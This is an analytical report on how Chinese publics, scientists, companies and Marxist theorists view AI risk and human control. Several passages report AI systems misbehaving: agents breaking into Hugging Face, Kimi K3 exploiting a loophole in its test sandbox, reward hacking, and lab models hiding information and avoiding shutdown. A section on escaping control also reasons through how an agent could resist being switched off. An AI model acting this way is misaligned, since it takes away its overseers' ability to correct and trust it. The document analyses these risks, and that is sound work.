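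Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks were slightly more willing to accept AI. The correlation between perceived risks and acceptance was 0.11, compared with 0.49 between perceived benefits and acceptance, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Ding and colleagues suggest that people who think hard about AI notice both its risks and its benefits, that people expect the benefits to outweigh the risks, or that people see risk as a normal part of progress when the government supports a technology.

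Some respondents may also choose high numbers whatever the question. The interviewers read out one statement that automated systems are competent and another that expressed wariness of them. People who agreed with the first should mostly have rejected the second, but the answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. Ding and colleagues decided that the second statement measured something else and left it out. But a correlation that small could also arise just because many respondents had a habit of agreeing.

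The main analysis also left out many of the people a household survey is meant to reach. Ding and colleagues removed everyone who answered "do not know" to a key question, which left 6,617 people, or 64% of the sample. Of these, 89.5% had at least a high school education, compared with about three in ten people in China's 2020 census. The averages therefore describe people with enough schooling or confidence to have an opinion about AI.

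### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked much more direct questions about catastrophe. They surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities, over three days in April 2024. They recruited the students through each university's "Treehole" (树洞), an online platform open only to current students, and paid each of them between 3 and 20 yuan through WeChat. About 60% of the respondents were men, which Corvino and Li thought was close to the real proportion at the two universities.

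| Statement | Agree | Neutral or unsure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 8.7% | 6% |
| The world should pause large-scale AI development for at least six months | 35.2% | 21% | 43.3% |
| AI will eventually be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 17.5% | 32.6% |
| AI could threaten the existence of the human race | 17.3% | 19% | 63.7% |
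| AI will be developed safely without US-China cooperation | 25.7% | 13.6% | 60.7% |

Eighty percent of the students expected AI to do more good than harm, so at least 15% of the sample must have held this view and still wanted development to stop for six months. Support for a pause was higher in the United States, where polls by YouGov and the research group Rethink Priorities found between 51% and 61% in favour.

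Chinese respondents to an earlier poll also preferred rules to a pause. The Center for Long-term AI, which Zeng Yi leads in Beijing, found that 27.4% supported a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4. When it asked whether every large model used in social services should have to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance, 90.8% said yes. The second question included no downside, which makes it easier to agree with.

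The students ranked AI that doesn't share human aims as the least likely of five causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults also ranked AI last when Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question.

The two countries differed more on whether AI could cause extinction at all. In a YouGov poll, 44% of American adults thought this was very or somewhat likely, while 17% of the students agreed that it could happen. American results vary with the question, though. Rethink Priorities got lower estimates when it asked about the next 10 or 50 years.

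The order changed when students ranked only the dangers of AI. Surveillance came first, with 26.6% of the first-place votes, followed by existential risk and misinformation. When Corvino and Li combined all the rankings, surveillance was still first, but misinformation moved ahead of existential risk. After these came political tension, wealth inequality, bias and, last, the suffering of AI systems. Existential risk was thus the main worry of a fairly large minority, and the rest ranked it lower. Some students may have ranked it highly because it would be so terrible, even though they thought it unlikely.

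The students seemed more worried than Americans in one respect. Corvino and Li reused a Rethink Priorities question about how much people worry about AI in daily life. About 49% of the students worried little or not at all, compared with 72% of American adults. The comparison is rough, because students at top universities probably think about AI more than most adults do. Still, it suggests that a population can expect more good from AI without worrying less.

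Six in ten students thought that AI would not be safe unless China and the United States worked together. They were surveyed more than two years before the dispute over Amodei's proposal, which may have made such cooperation seem less likely or more urgent. Xiaojun Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance*, found that people who saw AI as good for society and favoured international cooperation had more trust in a wide range of organisations and countries, including rivals.

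Future officials and engineers are probably well represented among these students, so their views matter out of proportion to their numbers, but they are a poor guide to what a factory worker in Henan thinks. Almost all of the surveys described here also predate the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The latest Ipsos poll took place a few months before the break-in.

### Control or connection

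Official texts say that people must control AI. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked ordinary respondents how much control they wanted. The researchers started from a psychological theory that European American culture encourages people to see themselves as separate individuals who act on their surroundings, while Chinese culture encourages people to see themselves as connected to their surroundings and shaped by them. They therefore expected European American respondents to want control over AI and Chinese respondents to want a relationship with it.

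The 116 Chinese, 127 European American and 105 African American participants each read about one of six imagined AI systems, chosen at random. The systems' jobs were managing a home, looking after people's well-being, helping a team, teaching, protecting wildlife and checking factory products. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was "for people to have control over what" the AI did and to have "a sense of connection" with it.

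| Group | Importance of control | Importance of connection |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 3.72 | 3.81 |
| African American | 4.08 | 3.13 |
| European American | 4.21 | 2.61 |

Chinese and European American respondents differed by about half a point on desire for control and by more than twice that on desire for connection. The Chinese respondents still wanted control, scoring above the midpoint of 3, but they gave connection about the same weight. European Americans cared far more about control than connection.

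The contrast was sharper when participants had to choose between two descriptions of an ideal AI. Ge and colleagues scored the options 1 and 2, so the percentage who chose each can be calculated from the average score. About 76% of Chinese respondents preferred an AI with autonomy to one with little, compared with 28% of European Americans. About 82% wanted it to have feelings, compared with 24%. An AI that interacts with people on its own terms was preferred by 52% of Chinese respondents and 20% of European Americans.

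These answers fit badly with the Chinese guidelines of May 2026, which give users the final say over what AI agents do. They clash less with Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control. None of the six systems was dangerous, and no participant had to imagine one that resisted being switched off. A parent might want an AI tutor to choose the next lesson without asking and still expect to be able to turn it off.

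The study has other limits. The Chinese participants, recruited in Beijing, were 70% male, 32 years old on average and higher on their country's income scale than the Americans were on theirs. A third of the Chinese recruits failed the attention checks, although the results were the same when Ge and colleagues included them. The differences between the groups also remained after they adjusted for age, sex, income and familiarity with AI. But researchers can't randomly assign people to a culture, so the groups may differ in other ways that affect their answers. For example, Americans might want more control because they trust technology companies less. Ge and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary.

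Ding and colleagues' national survey casts some doubt on the result about connection. Its respondents rated how acceptable they found 11 kinds of AI on a 7-point scale. Household robots scored highest (5.66) and virtual companions lowest (3.96). If Chinese people generally wanted an emotional bond with AI, virtual companions should have scored higher, since they are built to provide one. One explanation is that people want a helpful machine to be friendly but find it odd to use a machine as a friend. The Beijing group was also about ten years younger on average than the national sample.

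### The last bus

Qian traces the fear behind some of China's enthusiasm for AI to the layoffs of the 1990s. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million workers had lost their jobs in state enterprises, especially in the industrial northeast. Many had also relied on their work unit (单位, *danwei*) for housing, medical care and childcare, and had made most of their friends there. Meanwhile, people in the Pearl River Delta in the south were getting rich.

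According to Qian, people attributed these opposite fates to individual effort, a view the state encouraged, and believed that those who failed had been too slow to adapt. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, in which every new opportunity looks like the final one. Learning English once seemed like the last bus, and later learning to code did. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses on AI. In 2026, pensioners and office workers queued outside technology companies to have engineers install the AI agent OpenClaw for them, even though the government had repeatedly warned that it was insecure.

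Someone with this attitude could truthfully tell Ipsos that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, and mean either that it is as necessary as English once was or that it is good for the country, whatever it does to them. Qian quotes an economist who compared the reforms of the 1990s to major surgery that the patient needed to survive. She also cites figures that 95% of people in China are willing to accept AI and 49% expect it to replace jobs.

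Several countries without that history have scores similar to China's, so it can't be the main reason China's are high. Over 80% of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore also expect AI to change their lives profoundly within five years, and Stanford ranks these countries among the most optimistic in the world. Chinese respondents were also more hopeful than most about AI's effect on their own jobs and the job market, which is hard to explain if they were mostly afraid. In the Melbourne survey, 82% said they had experienced or seen benefits from AI. Qian herself accepts that some of the enthusiasm is genuine.

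Researchers could test her argument with existing data. Melbourne and KPMG asked employees whether they were concerned about being left behind if they didn't use AI at work. If Qian is right, the most concerned employees should also be among the keenest users. The Academy of Social Sciences survey covers the whole country, so researchers could also use it to check whether northeasterners old enough to remember the layoffs answer differently from people of the same age in the south.

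Even if she is right, the fear she describes is of losing a job or social standing. Her account would show that enthusiastic people can be anxious, but not that they fear losing control of AI. People who believe that everyone must adopt AI may be especially reluctant to ask whether anyone can stop it.

### How freely people answer

People in China may also hesitate to criticise something the government supports. In *Political Trust in China*, Lianjiang Li (2025) examines surveys since the 1990s in which large majorities said they trusted the government. Li argues that this trust is closer to hope than to a binding expectation, because citizens can't vote the government out. Some of the 69% who told Melbourne's researchers that current safeguards were sufficient may have been expressing the same hope.

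The pressure probably makes people sound more content than they are. It should be greater when someone from a state institution interviews them at home than when they fill in a form online. The household survey still recorded fairly high perceived risk, so its figure of 4.50 may be an underestimate. But the official press openly discusses job losses and biased algorithms, so respondents had little reason to hide their views on those subjects.

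Questions about the government are harder to interpret. When 85% of students say the government should regulate AI, they may be worried about AI, or they may think the government should regulate most things. Corvino and Li had no figures for how many Chinese people would say the same of other things, such as video games or food delivery.

Political scientists use list experiments to measure opinions that people may be reluctant to admit. Half of the respondents see three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same three and a sensitive one, such as "the government does too little to protect people from AI". If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 1.9, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement, although none of them has had to admit it. If only 25% agree when asked directly, about 15%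 of people may be hiding their opinion.

The students' answer about surveillance suggests that at least some people say what they think. They had given their WeChat IDs to receive payment, and WeChat accounts are normally tied to a person's real identity. They still chose surveillance as the most worrying use of AI, in a country where the state runs the largest camera networks. The option left out who would be watching, which may have made it easier to choose.

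## What scientists and AI companies say and do

Many Chinese scientists and company leaders have talked about losing control of AI, but their actions vary widely. Huang Tiejun (黄铁军), chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4, but his academy has not become a major producer of safety research.

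### Three scientists on loss of control

Huang is one of three scientists discussed in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay that draws mostly on speeches and articles in Chinese. The others are Zhou Bowen (周伯文), director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Zhang Bo (张钹), who helped set up AI research at Tsinghua University in 1978. The essayist picked them partly because they often speak about safety, so they may be more worried than most of their colleagues.

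In 2015, Huang argued that nothing fundamental prevented engineers from building a "superbrain", which could run without rest, cooperate at any scale and improve itself. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted he couldn't tell whether it would be an angel or a devil. In 2024 he predicted that within 20 years AI would do anything humans can do, and much faster, and asked 还要我们干什么? ("what will be left for us to do?").

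Huang's advice has changed since he signed the letter calling for a pause. In a 2025 interview he said that people shouldn't blunt a spear because it is too sharp, but should build stronger shields. The two positions are compatible, since developers could spend a pause working on defences. But a government whose first priority is innovation will find a call for better defences much easier to accept than a call for a pause.

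At a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, Zhang said that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He said people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots were about as intelligent as humans. He was talking about neural networks whose behaviour people struggle to control, and he was most concerned about biased algorithms and deepfake fraud.

Zhang also believes that an intelligent machine needs some freedom and initiative, and so can't obey people completely. This is hard to reconcile with Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control. Zhang wants restrictions on machines that surpass people, because he expects people to lose control of them. He is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress such problems.

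Zhou came to the subject later but has done more about it. In his "AI-45° Law", he argues that safety should improve as fast as capability, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. However, safety and capability have no common unit, so a laboratory can produce almost any angle by choosing its own scales. Zhou has also sorted safety methods into a "ladder", from training that roughly aligns a model to techniques that let the model reflect on its own values. The essayist objects that some rungs, such as understanding a model's internal workings, are still research goals.

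All three are clearer about the danger than about the remedy. In a 2021 paper, Huang and six colleagues recommended that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental tasks, develop human-like consciousness. In the same paper, they also treated consciousness as the quality that lets a machine escape control.

### Reasons to worry less

Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, argues that getting useful AI to everyone matters more to China than the grand narrative of AGI. Qian writes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, takes a similar view. Their argument is about what a country with a shrinking workforce and too few chips should do first, and neither denies that advanced AI could be dangerous.

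Other scientists have a technical reason to doubt that AI will suddenly get out of control. Qian found that many of them think human-level intelligence requires practice in the physical world. A model would learn from language and images, predict the effects of its actions, carry them out through a robot and train on the results. Andrew Yao (姚期智), the only Chinese winner of computing's Turing Award, calls such "embodied" AI crucial if machines are to understand the physical world. Robots practise far more slowly than software can rewrite software, so people would have more time to notice problems.

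This argument counts against a sudden intelligence explosion, but it is much weaker against loss of control in general. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without physical bodies. Zhang and Zhou both place embodied AI at the last stage before AGI, but still warn about control. The theory also suits China, which is short of chips and strong in robotics. Qian points out that American companies, which have plenty of chips, have an equally convenient reason to believe that software is enough.

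According to the journalist Liza Lin's *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* ("China Has No Time for AI Panic", 2026), the engineers and safety specialists she interviewed knew about existential risks but, for now, saw loss of control as an American problem. They were much more concerned with catching up. Her interviewees weren't a representative sample, so the interviews can't show how common this view is among Chinese AI researchers.

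The evidence suggests that the problem is not only American. Lin herself writes that agents from leading Chinese and American laboratories had caused security breaches that summer. An American security firm cited by Thorbecke said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its closed environment during a cybersecurity test.

### Eric Xu's case for speeding up

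On 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu (徐直军), gave Chinese developers advice based on the engineers' view. According to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026), he said American companies have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, and that they may perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers can't. He said Chinese developers may therefore need to "speed up their pace" until they too can "feel the risks", but should balance development against risk.

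The premise is reasonable. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) notes that Zilan Qian similarly told the *Wall Street Journal* that people at American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" because progress there is faster. Some kinds of misbehaviour may also appear only in very capable models, so researchers without such models couldn't study them.

But the conclusion doesn't follow, because Chinese developers can learn from incidents that other companies report and test their current models for early signs of the same behaviour. If they speed up first, they will meet the danger before they have practised dealing with it. Huawei would also benefit from the advice, because it is the main domestic supplier of the computing equipment that advanced AI needs. Huawei already can't meet demand for this equipment.

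In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Martin Chorzempa, an economist in Washington, gives another reason for the lack of urgency. He says Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and think they can borrow American work on alignment and security. Borrowing that work depends on American companies publishing what they learn and Chinese companies making the effort to apply it.

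### AI that improves itself

Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai, is trying to build the kind of system that most worries many American researchers. In July 2026 its founder, Tang Jie (唐杰), announced a two-year plan in a letter to employees, according to TechNode's English-language report *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). The company would focus on long tasks, agent systems that run themselves, full self-training (完全自我训练) and safety governance (安全治理).

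Zhipu can afford to try. Two days before the letter, it sold new shares worth HK$31.4 billion and said it would spend all the money by the end of 2027, according to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) ("China's Most Anthropic-Like Company Wants to Move 'Three Mountains'"). The three mountains are the obstacles Tang sees on the way to AGI, and the plan has an item for each. 字母榜 explains that safety is the fourth item because people will have to limit AI's development once it overcomes these obstacles and exceeds human intelligence.

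In November, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (Li, 2026) reported that Tang considered recursive self-improvement both a critical path to AGI and a source of new risks for human oversight. Like Amodei, Tang is warning about technology that his own company is building. A list of priorities doesn't show how much Zhipu will spend on safety.

Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu (姚顺雨), calls AI self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. Yao used to work at OpenAI, and in January he and Tang spoke at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit covered in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Chinese regulators expressed more concern about self-improvement in version 3.0 of their safety framework.

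DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is clearer about his ambition than about safety. Thompson writes that a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors in May 2026 showed Liang was devoted to building AGI. Thorbecke found a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by Liang, which warns that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy", though one word in a joint technical paper is weak evidence of his own views.

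However, DeepSeek does some practical work on the problem. An October issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's attempts to reduce reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

### Human-level AI or something beyond it

jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". In plainer words, they are convinced that human-level AI is coming but not artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed people. The difference matters for control, because people can check the work of a machine about as able as themselves but may be unable to judge the plans of one far beyond them.

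Much of what Chinese companies and scientists emphasise fits this impression. Qian describes their goal as "closer to building a human from the ground up" than to building the superbrain of code that many in Silicon Valley imagine. The loop they describe, which involves robots and sensors, is also much slower than the months-long timelines some American executives give.

Several leaders expect AI to go beyond human level. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (吴泳铭), argues that data written by humans limits AI to what humans have already expressed, and that contact with the physical world will let it go further. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) reported that in September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published "The Last AI Built by Humans", a five-stage plan for AI that improves itself. Thompson describes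 the fifth stage as AI that could govern its own improvement without human intervention. Such a system would probably not stop at human level.

AI with only human-level talent could still outmatch people. In an essay in May, Tang gave the example of an AI hacker that might be no more skilled than the best human hackers but could work around the clock in thousands of copies. A company that expects such systems, whatever it calls them, needs to plan for some of the dangers of superintelligence.

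The suggestion therefore fairly describes what many Chinese companies talk about, but it oversimplifies what their leaders think possible. What companies say is also a poor guide to their research. Qian cites two organizations that did not use the phrase "recursive self-improvement": MiniMax, which said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code, and a state-backed Shanghai laboratory whose system discovered more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days.

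### Who signed, and what followed

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance under the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) found that the text closely followed promises AI companies from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul. Companies renewed the Chinese commitments in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek was not among them.

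According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by then, and compliance elsewhere was patchy. This gives some reason to doubt that the 17 companies have kept their separate Chinese commitments, though it doesn't settle the question. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported in 2026 that 13 companies had since signed further commitments about agents.

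Western companies' safety records are not reassuring either. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, graded nine companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and gave none of them more than a C- for existential safety. Its reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Mistral didn't answer the institute's questionnaire, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

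China also has a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Leading institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in Paris in February 2025. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, Zhou Bowen, Zeng Yi and the former diplomat Fu Ying. Its founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

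CnAISDA had little means of setting such thresholds itself. AI Frontiers found that in 2025 it had no dedicated staff or budget, and no Chinese-language website. It is called a network in Chinese, and Carnegie Endowment describes it as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models. Some of its members do test them, but they did not need CnAISDA to do so.

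### What the tests found

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further than most Chinese institutions. In July 2025 it worked with Concordia AI to publish a framework for managing frontier risks. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model should not cross. The laboratory used it to test Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and AI that does AI research without supervision.

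The testers used software from Britain's AI Security Institute, which makes their results easier to compare with Western ones. An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added ways to reduce the risks as well as measure them. But a laboratory can't order a company to hold back a model that crosses a red line.

Concordia AI, which published the latest edition of its *State of AI Safety in China* report in July 2026, also runs a platform that monitors models from different companies. In May, it reported that models were getting better at refusing dangerous requests but no better on tests of whether they might slip out of human control.

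The platform has tested both American and Chinese models, so this finding describes the industry and doesn't by itself show that Chinese companies are worse. Results from before 2026 do show differences between companies. In *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk scores in every area. Risk scores for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models rose and then fell for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical risks. Scores for xAI's Grok rose sharply for loss of control.

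The highest risk score that any model had reached rose 50% for loss of control, compared with 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks and 17% for chemical risks. This measure can never fall, so a single high-risk model can push it up while most models become safer. In August, Concordia AI announced that its risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform the month before, so some of the rise may reflect new tests.

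Companies have stronger reasons to work on misuse than on loss of control. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories tend to treat safety as a duty to comply with rules, and thought proposals about loss of control were unlikely to win much support. China's content rules already give companies a reason to build guardrails. These also help against misuse, but they don't show whether a model would deceive its testers.

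Recent conduct fits this explanation. CAICT rated two coding models as high risk in its safety tests, according to ChinAI. In October, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also set up a new safety department that autumn.

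### Who the statements are for

Some critics say that Chinese scientists talk about AI safety because foreigners like to hear it. These critics think that researchers who want to publish and travel abroad learn the approved phrases, and that officials are happy for the world to think China is cautious.

The essayist who wrote about Huang, Zhou and Zhang argues that their statements were unlikely to be a campaign to fool foreigners. Most were made in Chinese on Chinese platforms, often in speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them in English. The people they were most likely to influence were Chinese readers with some interest in AI.

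This is a good reply to the charge that the statements are propaganda aimed at foreigners, but it doesn't prove that the statements are sincere. Scientists can also try to impress the people at home who award grants and promotions. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* accepts that some experts may want to look like visionaries, especially those who are new to the subject and have little of substance to say. That explanation is less plausible for Huang, who was writing about superhuman machines in 2015.

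The reply is also much weaker for CnAISDA, which its founders launched in Paris and which had no website that most Chinese people could read. Even so, an organisation built mainly to talk to foreigners may have members who mean what they say, and Zhou's laboratory had produced tests as evidence of this. The money and staff an organisation provides are better evidence of its commitment than what its members say in speeches.

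### How foreign debates reach Chinese regulators

In Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment's account of Chinese policymaking, scientists' statements matter even when no law follows immediately. He uses "world of ideas" to mean the scholars, journalists and other experts who debate a problem before officials write rules about it. These people read foreign research, explain it in Chinese and connect it to problems officials already care about. When a regulator needs a definition or a list of risks, it can take one from this discussion.

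The idea behind Zhou's AI-45° Law may have reached him this way. He introduced the law soon after METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, published a blog post with a similar graph of dangerous capabilities against protective measures. By 2026 Zhou was chairing a group that writes Chinese standards on AI safety, with vice-chairs from four official bodies, including CAICT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI.

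Other ideas reach the top leadership directly. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning (郑南宁), a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI at a session chaired by Xi. Qian also found that the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 closely matched language that scientists had used earlier. The plan includes swarms of agents, which Zhang Yaqin (张亚勤) of Tsinghua had spoken about in 2025, and combining general and specialised models, which Zhou had argued for in 2024.

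Scientists also borrow phrases from officials, so matching phrases don't prove who influenced whom. Some state-backed laboratories, for example, justify AGI research as part of "AI+", the government's programme for using AI across the economy. The ideas that Qian traced into the Five-Year Plan were also about building more capable AI, so scientists can influence policy towards ambitious development as easily as towards caution.

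Foreign warnings may lose some of their force in China. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans judge every AI incident and breakthrough by whether it means AGI is close, while China's political leaders have not reached that conclusion and see AI as a tool for many industries. An official who thinks this way can accept a scientist's warning about loss of control and still treat it as one risk among many, as the regulators did in 2024.

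## What scholars and theorists write about human primacy

Chinese Marxists have worked out, in some detail, a theory behind the official view of AI as a tool. They draw it from Karl Marx's writing on machines and use it to defend 人的主体地位 (human primacy), the claim that people must remain the ones who judge and decide. Other scholars doubt that "tool" is still the right word for something that may become cleverer than its users. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang (赵汀阳) thinks that a self-aware machine could end human existence.

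### The argument from Marx

Yang Jianlei, a computer scientist at Beihang University, set out the argument in *Red Flag Manuscripts* in June 2026. Yang wants readers to stop treating AI as a "quasi-subject" (类主体) and look at how it works. The reasoning has four steps:

1. People make machines, and each machine stores some of the labour and knowledge of its makers. Marxists call this objectified labour (物化劳动).
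2. AI is a machine of this kind. It compresses huge amounts of data, finds patterns in them and makes predictions, which lets it simulate intelligent behaviour.
3. Simulating intelligence doesn't give AI a consciousness, value judgements or moral responsibility of its own.
4. Something without these qualities can't be a subject. AI is therefore an instrument of production, and people remain the subject.

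Yang concludes that AI should take over heavy, dull and dangerous work so that people can do something more creative. Yang attributes both the fear that machines will replace humanity and the belief that algorithms can solve everything to ignorance of the technology.

The next essay in the same issue, by Wang Xiaowei (王小伟), draws a less comforting lesson from Marx. Wang quotes Marx's description of machines as "organs of the human brain" made by human hands, but says Marx saw technology as more than a way to work faster, because it also changes how society is organised and what kind of subjects people become, as gunpowder did when it destroyed the knights. Wang worries about people who hand their writing, translation and programming to a model, or who prefer a chatbot's company because real relationships involve waiting and misunderstanding. *The Crisis of Human Subjectivity in the Era of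 Artificial Intelligence* similarly describes the crisis as a loss of free will and privacy and a growing estrangement from oneself. The losses described in both texts could occur even if machines always obeyed people.

The third step has support from outside Marxism. *Why Artificial Intelligence Lacks Consciousness* (Zhai, 2026) argues that consciousness requires subjective experience and a biological brain. The argument relies partly on two thought experiments. In the "Chinese room", a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. The other imagines a "philosophical zombie", a being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. If something can behave like a person without experiencing anything, a chatbot's fluency does not prove that it is conscious.

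Other Chinese philosophers reject this step. In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, Wang and Ma argue that AI could in principle be conscious. They rely on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does, which implies that silicon could support the same mental states as brain cells.

### Whether a tool can escape control

Even if all four steps are correct, it doesn't follow that AI cannot escape control. A subject must be able to judge and bear responsibility, but something that is not a subject can still escape control if people cannot stop or correct it. A river, for example, can burst its dam without having a will. An AI agent could resist being switched off if it had a target, some means of acting, and calculations showing that it would miss the target once it was off.

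Zhai's zombie example illustrates the same point. By definition, a zombie behaves exactly as a conscious person would, so a zombie tyrant would seize power just as effectively as a conscious one. Even if philosophers proved that AI has no inner life, engineers would still have to prevent it from seizing power.

Yang writes that machines have developed from tools that passively execute orders into agents that perceive, decide and actively cooperate. Yang calls for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and does not claim that tools are always controllable. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026) ("From Technological Change to Global Governance"), Zhou Li (周力) calls AI a tool into which people have put their labour and knowledge, but also says that it could escape control (脱离控制) if its algorithms are biased, its data distorted or its governance poor. He cites experiments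 in which advanced models exploited flaws in a system, hid information and tended to avoid shutdown commands, but notes that this happened under laboratory conditions.

The tool argument is more useful for deciding who is responsible. If AI can't bear responsibility, a company can't blame its model for harm. Cao Jianfeng (曹建峰), a law scholar at Shenzhen University, develops this in *当算法参与决策，安全如何保障？* ("When Algorithms Take Part in Decisions, How Can Safety Be Guaranteed?", 2026), arguing that the law should never recognise AI as a legal subject and should treat it as a product. Victims would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but they wouldn't need to prove an obscure technical fault. Companies would then spend more on testing to avoid paying compensation.

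Theorists also use "human primacy" to mean both a fact about AI and a duty people have. The editors of *Red Flag Manuscripts* urge readers to hold fast to people's position as the subject, which would be unnecessary if the nature of AI guaranteed it. In *Qiushi*'s *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026) ("Let Technology Forever Be a Human Tool"), Wen Ping (文平), a pen name, repeats that AI is stored labour, but also warns that people could become mere "data nodes" if AI decided who gets information, resources and opportunities while the public could neither understand nor question it. The title is therefore better read as a demand than as a prediction.

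### Marxists who blame capital

Several Marxists think the danger of AI lies with whoever owns it. Deng Jia (邓佳), a lecturer at the Central Party School, where the Party trains its officials, argues in *数字文明主体性的理论审视* (2025) ("A Theoretical Examination of Subjectivity in Digital Civilisation") that the pursuit of profit inverts the relation between people and things, so that people end up serving a system built around data. Yuan, in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, argues that AI's benefits and risks both come from how people use it, which in turn depends on how society organises production. An essay from the Marxism Research Network cites Marx's remark that workers needed time to distinguish machinery from "its employment by capital" and to stop attacking the machines themselves.

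This theory explains why a delivery company might use an algorithm to squeeze its drivers, or why a video app might promote rubbish that keeps people watching. It is less helpful in explaining why a model might deceive its testers, because engineers in a state laboratory could also train such a model by accident. A Marxist could reply that competition for profit makes companies release models before they understand them. That is probably true, and Amodei says much the same about the race between AI companies. But ending the race would only give engineers more time to solve the technical problem.

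The Western Marxist Federico Cugurullo, a geographer at Trinity College Dublin, goes further in *人工智能的隐晦政治*, which Jishou University's journal published in Chinese translation in May 2026. He calls uncontrollable AI a myth and says a few powerful people and organisations control AI through undemocratic political decisions. He thinks citizens should be able to steer its development or prevent it from the start. Liu Shengyu expressed a similar fear of AI's owners. However, a company can deny the public any say over its model and still lose control of the model itself. Cugurullo's complaint about undemocratic decisions would also apply to the Chinese government, unlike the usual Marxist criticism of capital.

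### Tang Shiqi's doubt

In August 2026, Tang Shiqi (唐士其), dean of Peking University's School of International Studies, published *当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？* ("When Machines Begin to Think, How Should Humans Get Along With Them?") in *Qunzhong* (群众), a Party magazine from Jiangsu province. He says AI already reasons more rigorously than the best human minds and draws on more data. He writes that people still hope to use AI as a tool and will never choose to be ruled by it. He asks how they can use a tool that is cleverer than they are, and whether they can remain masters of the world.

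Tang argues that people are still better than AI at morality, emotion and taste, and at 见识 (*jianshi*, "insight"), the sudden grasp of the heart of a matter. With these, people could guide AI through research that used to take years. But insight comes only from long study, which seems pointless when AI can answer every question. He calls this a trap. People will have to study at least as hard as before to stay good enough to direct AI.

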